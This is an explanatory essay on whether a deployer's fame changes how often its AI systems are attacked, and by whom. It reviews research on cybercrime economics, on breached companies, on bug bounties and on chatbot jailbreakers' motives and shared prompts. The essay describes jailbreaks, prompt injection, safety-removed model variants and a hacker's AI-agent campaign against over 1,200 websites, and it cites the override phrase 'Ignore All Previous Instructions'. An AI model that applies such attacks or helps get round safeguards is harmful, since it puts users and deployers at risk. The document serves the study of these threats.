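# Does a deployer's visibility change who attacks its AI, and why?

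## What visibility means and how it could change attacks

Organisations that build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems face several kinds of attack. Some attackers look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Others use prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as an email, so that the system acts against its own user or owner. Others attack the computers around the model, to steal passwords and files or to mount a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a service with traffic from many machines until legitimate users cannot reach it. Researchers were studying who carries out such attacks, and against whom, long before chatbots existed, but it is much less clear whether an organisation's fame changes how often people attack it, who attacks it and why.

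A model's developer is the company that trained it, and a deployer is anyone who offers users a system that runs on it. Two deployers might offer chatbots that run on the same model. One is a company that hundreds of millions of people know, and it may also be the model's developer. The other is a hobbyist who rents access to the model and has set up a bot to answer questions for a birdwatching club. A jailbreak that works on one chatbot may well work on the other. But a person who wants to post a screenshot of a chatbot swearing would obviously choose the famous company's, while a person whose program scans the internet for unlocked servers has no reason to prefer either.

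### Fame and the things that travel with it

Visibility here means how many potential attackers know of a deployer and recognise its name. It tends to correlate with the target's value to an attacker, how easily an attacker can reach the system, and how weakly the owner defends it, but it can easily vary independently of these factors. For example, a payroll firm unknown outside its trade may hold very valuable data. A forgotten test server may be open to the whole internet, and a famous laboratory may keep its most valuable files on machines that outsiders can't access.

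Criminologists have tried to separate the same factors using routine activity theory, which explains a crime by the meeting of a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone guarding it. *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime* (Leukfeldt and Yar, 2016) estimated how value, visibility, accessibility and guardianship affected whether 9,161 people had fallen victim to six cybercrimes. Visibility clearly played a role, while results for accessibility and people's own precautions varied. This supports an effect of fame less than it may seem to, because visibility in that theory means exposure to offenders, which an ordinary person gets by being active online and which is closer to being reachable than to being famous. *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory’s Applicability in Cybercrimes* also describes contradictory results across studies, including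 an earlier study by Leukfeldt in which online activity and accessibility did not raise the risk.

### Which motives need a famous target

*Common cyber attacks* (2016), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, lists the likely attackers as criminals after money, competitors and foreign intelligence services after an economic advantage, hackers who enjoy the challenge, "hacktivists" with a political cause, and insiders. It also mentions people who want to show off their skill. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) has a similar list and adds that most thrill seekers have little technical skill and rely on tools that anyone can download.

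An attacker who wants publicity needs a famous target almost by definition, because the audience must have heard of the victim unless the trick is so clever that the victim hardly matters. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, observes that this sort of attacker is done once he has broken in, because a few screenshots or a defaced web page are enough "if the attacker merely wants acknowledgement". Fame matters less to an attacker who wants lulz, meaning amusement at someone else's expense. A well-known victim is funnier, but a victim who reacts and a few friends to watch are enough. An attack on the birdwatchers' bot could provide both.

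Attackers driven by curiosity do not need a famous target. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) cites the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program, as an attack born of curiosity, and the worm went wherever it could spread. *Characterising Cybercriminals* (2022), a review of the research, cites several studies that support curiosity as a motive and several that support excitement or entertainment. Orly Turgeman-Goldschmidt, whose work is cited for both, interviewed 54 Israeli hackers. According to *Malicious User Experience Design Research for Cybersecurity* (2018), they spoke of fun, thrill, exploration, power, economic justice, revenge and how easy hacking was. The victim's prestige is not among the reasons listed. The same paper also reports a finding that curiosity and intellectual challenge are unrelated to how often people hack, so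 hackers' accounts of themselves may be a poor guide to how much they hack. If curious people do target a famous chatbot more than others, one reason may be that they already have it open.

An ideological attack needs a target that stands for something. In 1996 hackers altered the US Department of Justice's website to read "Department of Injustice", a joke that depends on readers knowing the department. But only the people in the dispute need to recognise the target, so a small firm that is notorious in one town or online community can be attacked for ideological reasons too.

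With money the case for fame is much weaker. Carlini and colleagues put the worth of an attack to a profit-seeking criminal like this:

value = (profit per exploit) × (number of victims) − (cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit)

An exploit is a working method of abusing a flaw. The profit from one rises with the number of victims and doesn't depend on whether people recognize the software's name. Software with 10,000 users takes less work to break than software with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals have mostly left little-used software alone. A component that sits unnoticed inside ten million devices is as profitable to attack as a well-known product on as many devices.

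Fame could indirectly help a criminal find profitable victims. Herley points out that nobody can tell from outside which targets will be profitable. If 1 target in 10,000 would pay and the criminal needs 1 attempt in 20 to succeed, he must find an observable feature that is 500 times more common among the targets that would pay than among the rest. A well-known name might be part of such a feature, because it is a sign that the owner may be rich.

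Most recorded attacks have this financial motive. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 31,000 security incidents, over 22,000 of them confirmed data breaches, in organisations in 145 countries. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a security vendor's digest of the full results, lists money as a motive in 88% of cases and espionage in 13% (one attack can have two motives). These shares describe intrusions into organisations and should not be applied to jailbreaks, because people who coax a chatbot into saying something rude will rarely appear in such data.

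A spy has to know where the secrets are. A target's reputation among specialists is enough for that, even if the public has never heard of it. An obscure supplier to a famous laboratory may be a better route to the laboratory's secrets than a direct attack.

### Three effects, and a simple model

If visibility does matter, it could change the attack pressure (the number of attempts a system receives in a given time), the attacker mix (the shares of those attempts that come from people with different motives, skill and persistence), and the chance that any one attempt succeeds. These need not change together. For example, a thousand bored teenagers make far more attempts than one patient intelligence service but pose less danger. Visibility could lower the chance of success, because it usually brings money for defence and outsiders who report flaws, or raise it, because people share tricks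 that work. There is little data on how visibility affects the chance of success. Gandal, Riordan and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions on Incidents in Israeli Enterprises*, remark that evidence connecting firms' spending on defence to their likelihood of being attacked "has been very hard to come by".

A rough model must also distinguish untargeted attacks from directed ones. An untargeted attack hits any system that a scan or mass mailing happens to reach, whoever owns it. A directed attack hits a target that the attacker chose because of who it is. Chatham House's *What is a cyberattack?* (2022) gives an example of each: phishing emails sent to vast numbers of addresses, and Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's nuclear systems. The NCSC advises every organisation connected to the internet to assume that it will suffer untargeted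 attacks. Directed attacks can take months to prepare and often do more damage.

Herley's economics explains why both kinds persist. Some attacks scale, so doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost. The rest take effort for each victim, and there are too few attackers to target everyone. Even if there were two million of them, two billion internet users would outnumber them a thousand to one. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley concluded that an attacker who spends effort on each victim must choose victims of well above average value, and that this value must be both visible and concentrated among a few people, so most people never face most attacks.

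Put together, this gives

attack pressure = F + D(v)

where F is a floor of untargeted attacks, which depends on how reachable the system is, and D(v) is the number of directed attacks, which rises with visibility v. The figures in the table are invented and only show how the parts combine. They assume one directed attempt a day for every 100,000 people who know the deployer's name, with 500 people knowing the hobbyist and 500 million knowing the company.

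| Invented figures | Hobbyist's bot | Famous chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attempts per day | 200 | 200 |
| Directed attempts per day | 0.005 | 5,000 |
| Chance that an untargeted attempt succeeds | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance that a directed attempt succeeds | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Successful attacks per year | about 7.5 | about 18 |

The famous chatbot receives 26 times as many attempts but only about two and a half times as many successful attacks. The mix of successful attackers differs even more. Nearly everyone who gets into the company's system targeted it on purpose, while nearly everyone who gets into the hobbyist's has no idea whose it is. The example's least realistic assumption is that directed attacks, D(v), rise linearly with fame. If Herley is right about concentration, D(v) stays near zero for almost all deployers and then climbs steeply for a few.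 A more valuable target would also attract more directed attacks at any level of fame, which makes the effect of visibility harder to measure.

### Why incident counts mislead

Comparing the number of recorded attacks on famous and obscure firms is an unreliable way to test the effect of visibility. An attack is recorded only if someone notices and reports it, and a firm's fame affects both the noticing and the reporting.

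An attack has to be noticed before it can be reported. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 42% of micro businesses and 46% of small ones reported a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, compared with 65% of medium and 69% of large ones. Large firms may attract more attacks, but they also employ people to look for them. NCC Group, a security consultancy, notes that the survey probably understates the problem because it captures only incidents that organisations could identify and were willing to report. A hobbyist with no logs and no security staff would truthfully answer that he knew of none. The type of attack also matters, since users notice a DDoS attack at once, while most malware is designed to stay hidden. Attackers who want publicity, the motive that most depends on a famous victim, announce their attacks themselves, so those attacks are the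 most fully recorded.

Uneven reporting also distorts the record of who gets attacked. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) found evidence consistent with under-reporting, and noted that the US securities regulator was revising its rules to make publicly owned companies disclose more. Hobbyists have no such duty, so attacks on them may be less likely to be reported. But a famous company has more reputation to lose by admitting an attack, so the bias may not all run in one direction.

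The press makes a further selection when it chooses which victims to name. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), an October article by a Reuters reporter in Claims Journal, describes a hacker who broke into the websites of more than 100 companies. It names the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins, but not two smaller businesses that also confirmed they had been compromised. Someone who built a dataset from that story would conclude that the hacker preferred big brands. Some datasets do draw on news stories. For example, the OECD's AI incident monitor based its entry *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026) on the text of an article. Publicity also affects large professional datasets. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that espionage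 accounted for 17% of the breaches in Verizon's 2025 edition, a 163% increase, and that Verizon's analysts attributed the growth mainly to public cases.

The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, may have no attacks to count, because people can jailbreak the model on their own computers or share safety-removed versions, which third parties have altered to stop them refusing requests (some are called "abliterated"). For servers, a honeypot partly solves this problem. It is a decoy system with no legitimate users that records whoever attacks it. A honeypot measures the floor of undirected attacks well but provides little information about directed ones, because it has no name for attackers to seek out.

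### Three rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that fame itself draws attackers. It best fits attackers motivated by publicity or ideology. It could be proved wrong, because it predicts that directed attacks should rise when a deployer becomes famous overnight, even if its system, assets and defences stay the same. The new attackers should include people with no financial interest.

The main rival explanation is that value and access attract attackers, and famous firms tend to have both. They are mostly rich, have many users and run many machines that face the internet. If this is right, an obscure firm with the same assets and exposure would attract the same attacks, and statistical studies of hacked firms should find that fame adds little to the risk of attack once they control for size. Since most recorded breaches are financially motivated, this is the natural starting assumption for intrusions.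 It explains less well the screenshot of the swearing chatbot, which is worth nothing unless people recognise the deployer's name.

According to the third hypothesis, automation makes fame irrelevant. Criminals ignored obscure targets because human effort was expensive, and Carlini and colleagues argued in 2025 that large language models would change this by finding thousands of easy flaws in products with only thousands of users. The campaign that Reuters described looks much like their forecast. The hacker gave AI agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions, and they tried to break into more than 1,200 e-commerce sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours of probing, which a criminal could once devote only to a chosen victim. The whole campaign used roughly $5,000 worth of model access, or about $4 for each site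 tried and $50 for each one breached, which is low enough that hardly any company is too obscure to be worth attacking.

This was not an isolated case. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September 2026. Many of the attackers use software designed for red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. An unprotected entry point that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

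This evidence shows that the floor, F, is rising, which is less than the hypothesis claims. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. An attacker who wants an audience still needs a victim the audience knows. The same cheap agents are also available to people who have a grudge against one famous company and until recently lacked the skill to act on it, so automation may raise directed attacks, D(v), as well as F. Fame would become irrelevant only if the floor rose so much faster than directed attacks that they became negligible by comparison, in both number and damage.

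## Who gets hacked among ordinary companies

Economists and computer scientists have compared lists of hacked organisations with organisations that were not hacked. Their data end before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they cover ordinary companies and websites. The effect of fame is hard to measure from these data, mainly because a famous company is nearly always large and rich as well.

### Visible companies and valuable ones

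The most direct evidence comes from *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which studied 307 successful attacks on 224 US public companies between 2005 and 2017. The researchers took the attacks from the database of the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group that collects reports of data breaches, and kept only cases in which an outsider used hacking or malware to get at personal information. They counted a company as more visible if it was larger, if it belonged to the Fortune 500 (*Fortune* magazine's list of the biggest US companies by revenue), or if large institutional investors owned more of its shares.

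They then fitted a probit regression, which gives each characteristic of a company a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability of a breach. After accounting for size, profitability, industry and other characteristics, they found a weight of 0.337 for Fortune 500 membership. In *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, an earlier version of the study with data ending in 2014, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018) put the average company's chance of a successful attack at 0.32% a year. Starting from that rate, Fortune 500 membership would raise the chance to about 0.84%, a little over two and a half times as high. Size also had a clear effect of its own. Institutional ownership had a weak effect in the later data and none in the earlier data.

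An effect of that size is weak evidence about fame, because Fortune 500 membership is a poor measure of it. The list ranks companies by revenue, so it includes wholesalers and pipeline operators that few people could name and leaves out small firms with famous products. The regression controls for size separately, but only under an assumed relationship between size and risk. If the largest companies face more risk than that relationship predicts, the Fortune 500 variable will pick up the difference. The researchers expected visible firms to suffer more attacks because hackers could exploit the valuable information there, which is an argument about value rather than visibility.

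Their other results also suggest that value and defence matter. Companies were more likely to suffer a breach if they had more intangible assets or if investors valued them highly relative to their assets. Financial firms are obvious targets for thieves but were not unusually likely to be breached, possibly because their defences are strong. Companies whose boards had a risk committee suffered fewer breaches. Having a committee predicted breaches better than Fortune 500 membership did, though it may simply be a sign of a careful company. In the regression that included committees, having one lowered the total by 0.412, while Fortune 500 membership raised it by only 0.245.

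The sample also excludes private companies, governments, universities and charities, as well as attacks that took only trade secrets, defaced a website or knocked a service offline. It has no failed attacks because nobody had data on them. In the earlier version, 82 of the 188 attacks hit a subsidiary, and the researchers counted each as an attack on the subsidiary's listed parent. The hacker may not have known who the parent was, and a company with many subsidiaries has more chances of appearing in the data.

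Looking only at successful attacks could also hide part of a preference for big names. Kamiya and colleagues offer a simple model in which a successful hack costs a company C, and keeping the yearly probability of one down to p costs A/p, where A reflects how expensive protection is. The company minimises

pC + A/p

which it does by choosing p = √(A/C). A company with four times as much to lose should therefore halve its risk, if protection costs it no more. Large companies do have more to lose, and yet hackers breach them more often. Either they attract many more attempts or their size makes them much more expensive to protect. Data on successes alone can't separate the two.

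*The Effect of Malicious Cyber Activity on the US Corporate Sector*, a study by Scherbina and Schlusche for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, includes a closer measure of fame, advertising spending. It compiles incidents at publicly traded firms, and the trade publication CIO Dive reports that the data run from January 1999 to January 2022. Companies that spent more on advertising were more likely to be attacked. The researchers think this is probably because companies that sell to consumers hold a lot of personal data about them. Companies with more cash were also at greater risk, possibly because they can pay larger ransoms. So were companies with defence contracts or intellectual property, and a company can have either without being widely known. Press coverage also makes an attack more likely to be reported, which would exaggerate any effect of advertising.

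Scherbina and Schlusche also found that a firm's risk rises after an economically linked firm suffers an incident. Attackers may be moving through business relationships, from a supplier to its customer, even when the supplier is obscure.

### Whether attacks simply follow size

Attackers may have no preference at all. *On the Anatomy of Cyberattacks* (Chang, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen. If hackers target large institutions because they expect bigger ransoms, those institutions spend more on defence, which makes attacking them less profitable. Small institutions are easier to break into but can't pay much. If the two effects cancel out, hackers might as well choose at random from the whole economy. In the paper's data, the average institution had about seven employees and only 1% were publicly traded, so nearly all victims of random attacks would be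 small and unlisted.

Chang and colleagues, by contrast, found that publicly traded companies were 9.32 times as likely to be victims as other institutions, and that every 100 extra employees raised the odds by 2.12%. They took 2,508 hacks between 2005 and 2019 from the breach database that Kamiya and colleagues used, and matched as many as they could to a commercial register of US businesses. For comparison, they added a random sample of about 415,000 workplaces, most of which had never reported a hack.

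The first of these figures probably overstates the effect of a stock-market listing. The regression gives a listing the same effect as about 10,600 extra employees, which suggests that it is partly standing in for size. The regression also assumes that each additional employee multiplies the odds by the same tiny amount, so a firm of 107 people comes out only 2% more at risk than a firm of seven. That is hard to believe, since the larger firm has 15 times as many people who might open a bad email. A regression that understates the effect of size tends to overstate the effect of a listing. Chang and colleagues also note that both small and large organisations have reasons not to report attacks, and they don't claim to know which way this biases the results.

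There is a better version of the size argument, in which attackers choose at random among people or machines instead of among companies. Say that each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of falling for a mass mailing that lets a criminal in. For a firm with n employees, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

This comes to 0.07% for a firm of seven people and 63% for a firm of 10,000, and the sender doesn't need to have heard of either. In the model of attack pressure, the floor F grows with a company's size even with no directed attacks. None of these company studies can rule out that much of the apparent effect of visibility arises this way.

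### Why obscurity protects against only some attacks

Herley distinguishes attacks that scale from attacks that need effort for each victim. Being unknown should help only against the second kind. Phishing is the standard example of an attack that scales. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, which reports on Herley's work, a criminal who already has the equipment pays a negligible amount more to send 10 million emails than to send five million. Such an attacker has no reason to leave out obscure targets, because skipping them would save almost nothing and identifying them might well cost more than attacking them.

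Every other kind of attack takes effort in proportion to the number of targets, and Herley argues that most types of attack are like this. Examples include spear-phishing, in which the attacker writes an email for one recipient, and guessing a password from the name of someone's dog. Even the "Nigerian prince" scam scales only at the start, because somebody has to correspond with each person who replies. Failed attempts take effort too, so these attackers can't try everyone.

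Profitable targets are also harder to pick out the rarer they are. If only 1 target in 100,000 would be profitable and the attacker needs one attack in ten to succeed, his method must select profitable targets at 10,000 times the rate it selects unprofitable ones. The equivalent ratio for mammograms is about 14.5, after decades of work and millions of examples. The method in Herley's illustration can reach 10,000 only by being so strict that it misses more than 99% of the profitable targets. So obscure targets escape this kind of attack, and so do most lucrative ones, because an outsider can't tell that they would be profitable.

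An unknown company should expect its full share of phishing, worms and automated scans, but very few attacks by someone who has studied it. Fame affects only attacks of the second kind, and only for a small group. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley notes that fame and wealth both follow power laws, distributions in which a few people have an enormous amount and almost everyone else has little. By his figures, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth.

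Herley's theory does not help much in separating fame from value, because his attacker wants money and cares about a famous name only as a clue to where the money is. Herley limits his argument to financially motivated crime and leaves open which targets are most at risk from other attackers.

### Popular software on unknown websites

If Herley is right, the victims of scalable attacks should have something technical in common, whoever they are. Vasek and Moore (2014), in *Replication data for: Identifying Risk Factors for Webserver Compromise*, tested this with a case-control study, a method epidemiologists use for rare diseases. The cases were web servers that hackers had taken over to host phishing pages or to redirect visitors to unlicensed online pharmacies. The controls came from a random sample of around 200,000 servers. Vasek and Moore looked for features more common among the cases.

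Servers running WordPress or Joomla, two content management systems (programs for building and running a website), were more likely to be among the hacked servers than those running no such system. Systems with a larger market share also had more break-ins. Surprisingly, hackers had taken over servers with outdated versions of WordPress less often than servers with recent ones. Vasek and Moore present evidence that this may be because few sites still run the old versions, which gives criminals less reason to write attacks for them.

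Updating can still protect a site. *Hacking is not random* (Vasek, 2014), a talk on the same research, reported that owners updated fewer than 5% of hacked WordPress sites afterwards, but that hackers got back into the updated sites only about half as often as into the others. Owners who update may also be more careful in other ways. The two findings are compatible because an update can make a particular site harder to break into while also moving it into the group that criminals find most worth attacking.

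To learn how criminals find such sites, Richard Clayton and Tyler Moore examined publicly accessible logs in which a statistics program had recorded the search terms that led visitors to a site. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing sites hacked into via Google* reports their finding that three quarters of phishing websites were legitimate sites that someone had broken into, and that attackers had often found them by searching Google for vulnerabilities. Such a search returns every site with the flaw, so the birdwatching club would come up alongside a department store. Either would suit the criminal, who only needs a server to host his pages.

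Of all this evidence, the web server study is the least likely to mix up the effects of an owner's fame and wealth, because neither is of much use to a criminal who wants to host a phishing page. Its weakness is that sites running popular software may also be poorly defended. People with little technical skill often choose WordPress because it is easy to use, and they may neglect their sites. *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (2017), a study of web hosting companies, notes that break-in rates depend partly on how well customers keep their software up to date. The bias could also run the other way. *A Demand-Side Viewpoint to Software* (2018) calls the evidence on popularity mixed, and cites research in which more popular websites had adopted more of the basic security features. If well-known sites are better defended, comparing break-ins will make them look less attractive to attackers than they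 are.

### Hackers who want recognition

A company's fame should matter most to people who put effort into each target and want others to notice. That describes many of the freelancers who take part in bug bounties, in which companies invite outsiders to look for security flaws and pay for the ones they report. Finding a flaw in a famous company's product impresses other hackers and possible employers, and a few people have built consulting careers on such finds.

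In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) examined more than 50,000 valid reports submitted to programmes on HackerOne, the largest bug bounty platform, between August 2014 and January 2020. They used a company's number of Twitter followers as a measure of its brand. A company at the 75th percentile for followers received about 0.09 more valid reports a month than one at the 25th percentile, while the median programme received four. The equivalent difference for revenue was 0.05. The programme's age mattered far more. Old programmes received about 2.6 fewer reports a month than new ones, presumably because hackers had already found the easy flaws. Money wasn't the main attraction either, since a 10% larger bounty brought in only 1% to 2% more reports.

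This is the only one of these studies that measures public recognition fairly directly and separates it from revenue, and it finds almost no effect. That should count against the idea that fame attracts hackers, at least for companies in the middle of the range, but there are several reasons not to extend the conclusion further.

Sridhar and Ng counted valid reports, and a famous company might receive many more attempts without receiving more valid reports if its engineers have left fewer flaws to find. They mention that programmes open to everyone engage 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones but receive about ten times as many invalid reports. All the programmes in their data also started out private, so hackers needed an invitation, and an invited hacker has less freedom to pick a target for its name. They used statistical techniques to address reverse causation for some of their other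 variables, but their estimate for brand is a correlation based on follower counts from a single date.

The comparison between percentiles also leaves out the most famous companies, where fame should have the greatest effect. Sridhar and Ng's estimate works out at 0.375 extra reports a month for every million followers. This is negligible for most companies, but if the relationship holds for the most famous ones, a company with 10 million followers would receive nearly four more reports a month than an unknown one, about as many as the median programme receives in total. That fits the suggestion that nearly all companies face almost no directed attacks, while a few face a substantial number. However, Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect when they measured brand by web traffic instead, so the relationship itself is uncertain.

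Bug hunters' reports are also a poor guide to how much criminals value a target. Financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in other sectors, although that estimate is imprecise. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, has suggested that some hackers compare the bounty with what a flaw would sell for on the black market, and flaws in banks are easy to turn into money. If so, companies that are more valuable to criminals may receive fewer reports from bug hunters.

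### What carries over to AI systems

Vasek and Moore's result probably carries over best to AI. An obscure deployer can still run popular software. If a hobbyist's bot runs on a widely used model and server program, attackers have good reason to develop methods that work on both, and the hobbyist is exposed to those methods even if no one chose him as a target. A well-known company that runs its own unusual software may avoid some mass-produced attacks but attract more targeted ones.

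Herley's reasoning also applies here, but AI agents change the numbers. To break even, an attacker needs a success rate equal to the cost of one attempt divided by the gain from one success. Suppose that a success is worth $2,000 and that 1 target in 10,000 is profitable. If each attempt takes $100 of human effort, 1 attempt in 20 must succeed, so the attacker must find a sign that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest. At $4 an attempt, roughly what the hacker in the Reuters story spent on each shopping site, the sign need only be 20 times more common. At 20 cents, the attacker needs no sign and can attack everyone. Attacks that obscurity used to protect people from can therefore become scalable, and criminals will have less and less use for a famous name as a clue.

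The finding about emerging technology is also relevant, since CIO Dive lists AI-focused companies among those that Scherbina and Schlusche consider likely targets. But they explain this by saying that such companies have secrets worth stealing, which can be as true of an unknown start-up as of a famous laboratory.

The estimates themselves do not apply to attacks on AI. The yearly risk of 0.32% is for theft of personal data from US public companies. Nobody can convert it into a rate of jailbreaks or prompt injections, most of which would never have qualified for the database. The company studies also provide little evidence about attackers who want an audience, a laugh or a political effect, and a victim's fame should matter most to these attackers.

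The company data also contain few organisations that are famous without being large or rich, so even a perfect regression would have had few cases from which to estimate the effect of fame alone. In AI, however, a hobby project can become known to millions within weeks while its owner still has no revenue, no security staff and hardly anything worth stealing.

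## People who attack famous chatbots for fun and reputation

People who make chatbots misbehave rarely earn anything from it. Most of them need only a browser, and often the only result is a screenshot of the chatbot saying something rude. They therefore seem the most likely attackers to choose a target mainly for its fame. Researchers have interviewed them, asked ordinary users about the same behaviour and counted the jailbreaks that people share online. None of this research set out to measure how much a developer's fame matters, so the evidence on that point is indirect.

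### What early jailbreakers said about their motives

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) give the most detailed account in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, a preprint that the journal *PLOS ONE* published in January 2025. In December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, they interviewed 28 people for nearly an hour each. They began with the people most active in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking, asked each to suggest others, and stopped when new interviews were adding little. The participants included software engineers, academics, an artist, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems at the owner's request) and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

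The study used grounded theory, meaning the researchers built an explanation from what participants told them instead of testing a hypothesis. They deliberately avoided most counts, so the study shows what motives exist but only roughly how common they were. Most participants attacked the models for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Curiosity was another strong motive, and one participant described spending an hour or two on trial and error without having meant to start.

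Many were also worried about harm. One wanted people to see that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not have powerful AI under control. Another wanted developers to understand that they shouldn't build some applications while prompt injection has no fix, and gave the example of a website that generated illustrated children's stories and could be made to show gruesome pictures. Such worries can lead people to attack little-known websites as well as OpenAI's models.

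When the researchers asked about outside rewards, many participants mentioned credit from other people or attention on social media. One said 100,000 people had seen a post in which ChatGPT rewrote the song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*. Another hoped someone would hire him to attack models. A former improvisational comedian said that publishing the results and talking to the people who responded were part of the play, so fun and reputation can be hard to tell apart.

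The community was small. One participant thought that at most a dozen people on Twitter were really active, and compared how they picked up each other's ideas to improv. Such a group could admire a clever attack on a model unknown to the public. Participants also exchanged screenshots and tips on Reddit, Discord and Slack, and were careful to credit other people's work. Even professional red-teamers built their collections of methods partly from Twitter posts. Only one participant reported being criticized for publishing jailbreaks, by someone who thought it would encourage others to use them.

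Inie and colleagues called the activity "LLM red teaming" and described it as a manual, non-malicious team effort to find a model's limits. They said it also requires an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to try combinations without knowing why they work. Red teaming normally implies the owner's consent, which someone provoking ChatGPT at home for fun does not have. The researchers chose the term partly because participants said they had no interest in causing harm or breaking the law.

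### Whether public posters give a fair picture

Recruiting people who post publicly almost certainly makes jailbreakers look more harmless than they are. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal, but say they were studying the open sharing of jailbreaks and that a practice people kept secret would not count as red teaming. The absence of malice in their findings is therefore partly a result of how they defined the activity. A fraudster who jailbreaks a chatbot to write scam emails has good reason not to post about it, and even if he took part in the study, his activity would fall outside the definition. The study can't show what share of jailbreakers are malicious.

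The researchers were also close to the people they studied. One interviewee joined the two original researchers to help analyse the interviews. That probably helped them understand the community, but it also makes the study partly the community's account of itself. Few of the interviewees were women, although the researchers approached twelve people who weren't men. Only four of the twelve agreed to an interview.

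*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) avoids this recruitment problem. In June and July 2024, the researchers screened 3,270 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and then surveyed 906 who used chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter of these, 231 people, had deliberately tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. Their reasons included exploring the chatbot's capabilities and boundaries (129 mentions), entertainment (121) and getting a specific piece of information (120).

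So fun and curiosity are common among people who have never posted a jailbreak, which supports Inie and colleagues. But wanting the information was just as common, and that motive is much less prominent in the interviews. People could also want the information for almost any purpose, from finishing a gory scene in a novel to committing a crime. The survey offered only those three motives and a space for others, where few people would admit to planning a fraud. It also defined jailbreaking broadly enough to include one respondent who was trying to correct a misunderstanding. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" would often be a better description.

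The survey also shows that only a small part of the activity is public. About 36% of the adults screened used a chatbot weekly, and if a quarter of those had tried to get round a refusal, that is 9% of British adults, or around five million people. Hardly any of them can have been active in the circles from which Inie and colleagues recruited. Of the weekly users, 93% used ChatGPT and 21% used Google's Gemini. The survey didn't cover which chatbot people had tried to jailbreak, but most attempts must have been on ChatGPT, even if nobody cared about OpenAI's name, because people argue with the chatbot they already use.

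Some malicious jailbreakers also form communities. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined a thread on the anonymous forum 4chan where people make sexual images of others without their consent. Members prominently discussed jailbroken general-purpose models, along with model variants that anyone can download. They want the images, so a little-known model would serve them as well as a famous one if it produced them.

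*Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes social media users who try to jailbreak accounts they suspect of being automated. They want to expose the accounts as bots, not to get images or applause. Its example is a widely shared but unverified screenshot of a supposed Russian propaganda account. Here the account's operator is anonymous, and the attacker picks the account because of what it posts.

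### Which models the shared jailbreaks target

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, from 803 user accounts. Nearly four fifths of those accounts shared only one jailbreak, so most contributors were amateurs. But 28 accounts shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most prolific shared 36 over about eight months and quickly moved from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

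The paper also reports 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similarly worded prompts, not groups of people. Most clusters were tiny and lasted only weeks.

FlowGPT, a website for sharing prompts, provides the best evidence of which models people target because it required users to name the model each prompt was for. About 90% of the jailbreaks there were for GPT-3.5 and another 3% for GPT-4. The other sources are less useful because Shen and colleagues chose the Reddit groups and Discord servers by searching for "ChatGPT".

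These figures are weak evidence that jailbreakers go after the most famous developer, because both models belonged to OpenAI and fame doesn't easily explain the difference between them. GPT-4 was newer, more capable and more talked about, so breaking it should have earned more credit. If people were mainly after prestige, its share should have been much larger than 3%. But ChatGPT users had to pay for GPT-4, while GPT-3.5 was free. More likely, people wrote jailbreaks for the model they and their readers could use, though GPT-3.5 had also been available for longer. Fame still matters indirectly, because it is one reason so many people were using ChatGPT. Nanna Inie made a similar point to Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, when she said that the popularity of chat-based models had let the whole world experiment with their failures at once.

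Shen and colleagues also found signs that public posts leave out some prompts. Some Discord users explicitly asked others not to share their prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. One cluster of prompts, meant to draw out unethical or amoral answers, began on Discord and took 142 days to reach Reddit. A study of Reddit alone would therefore have missed some of the less innocent prompts for nearly five months.

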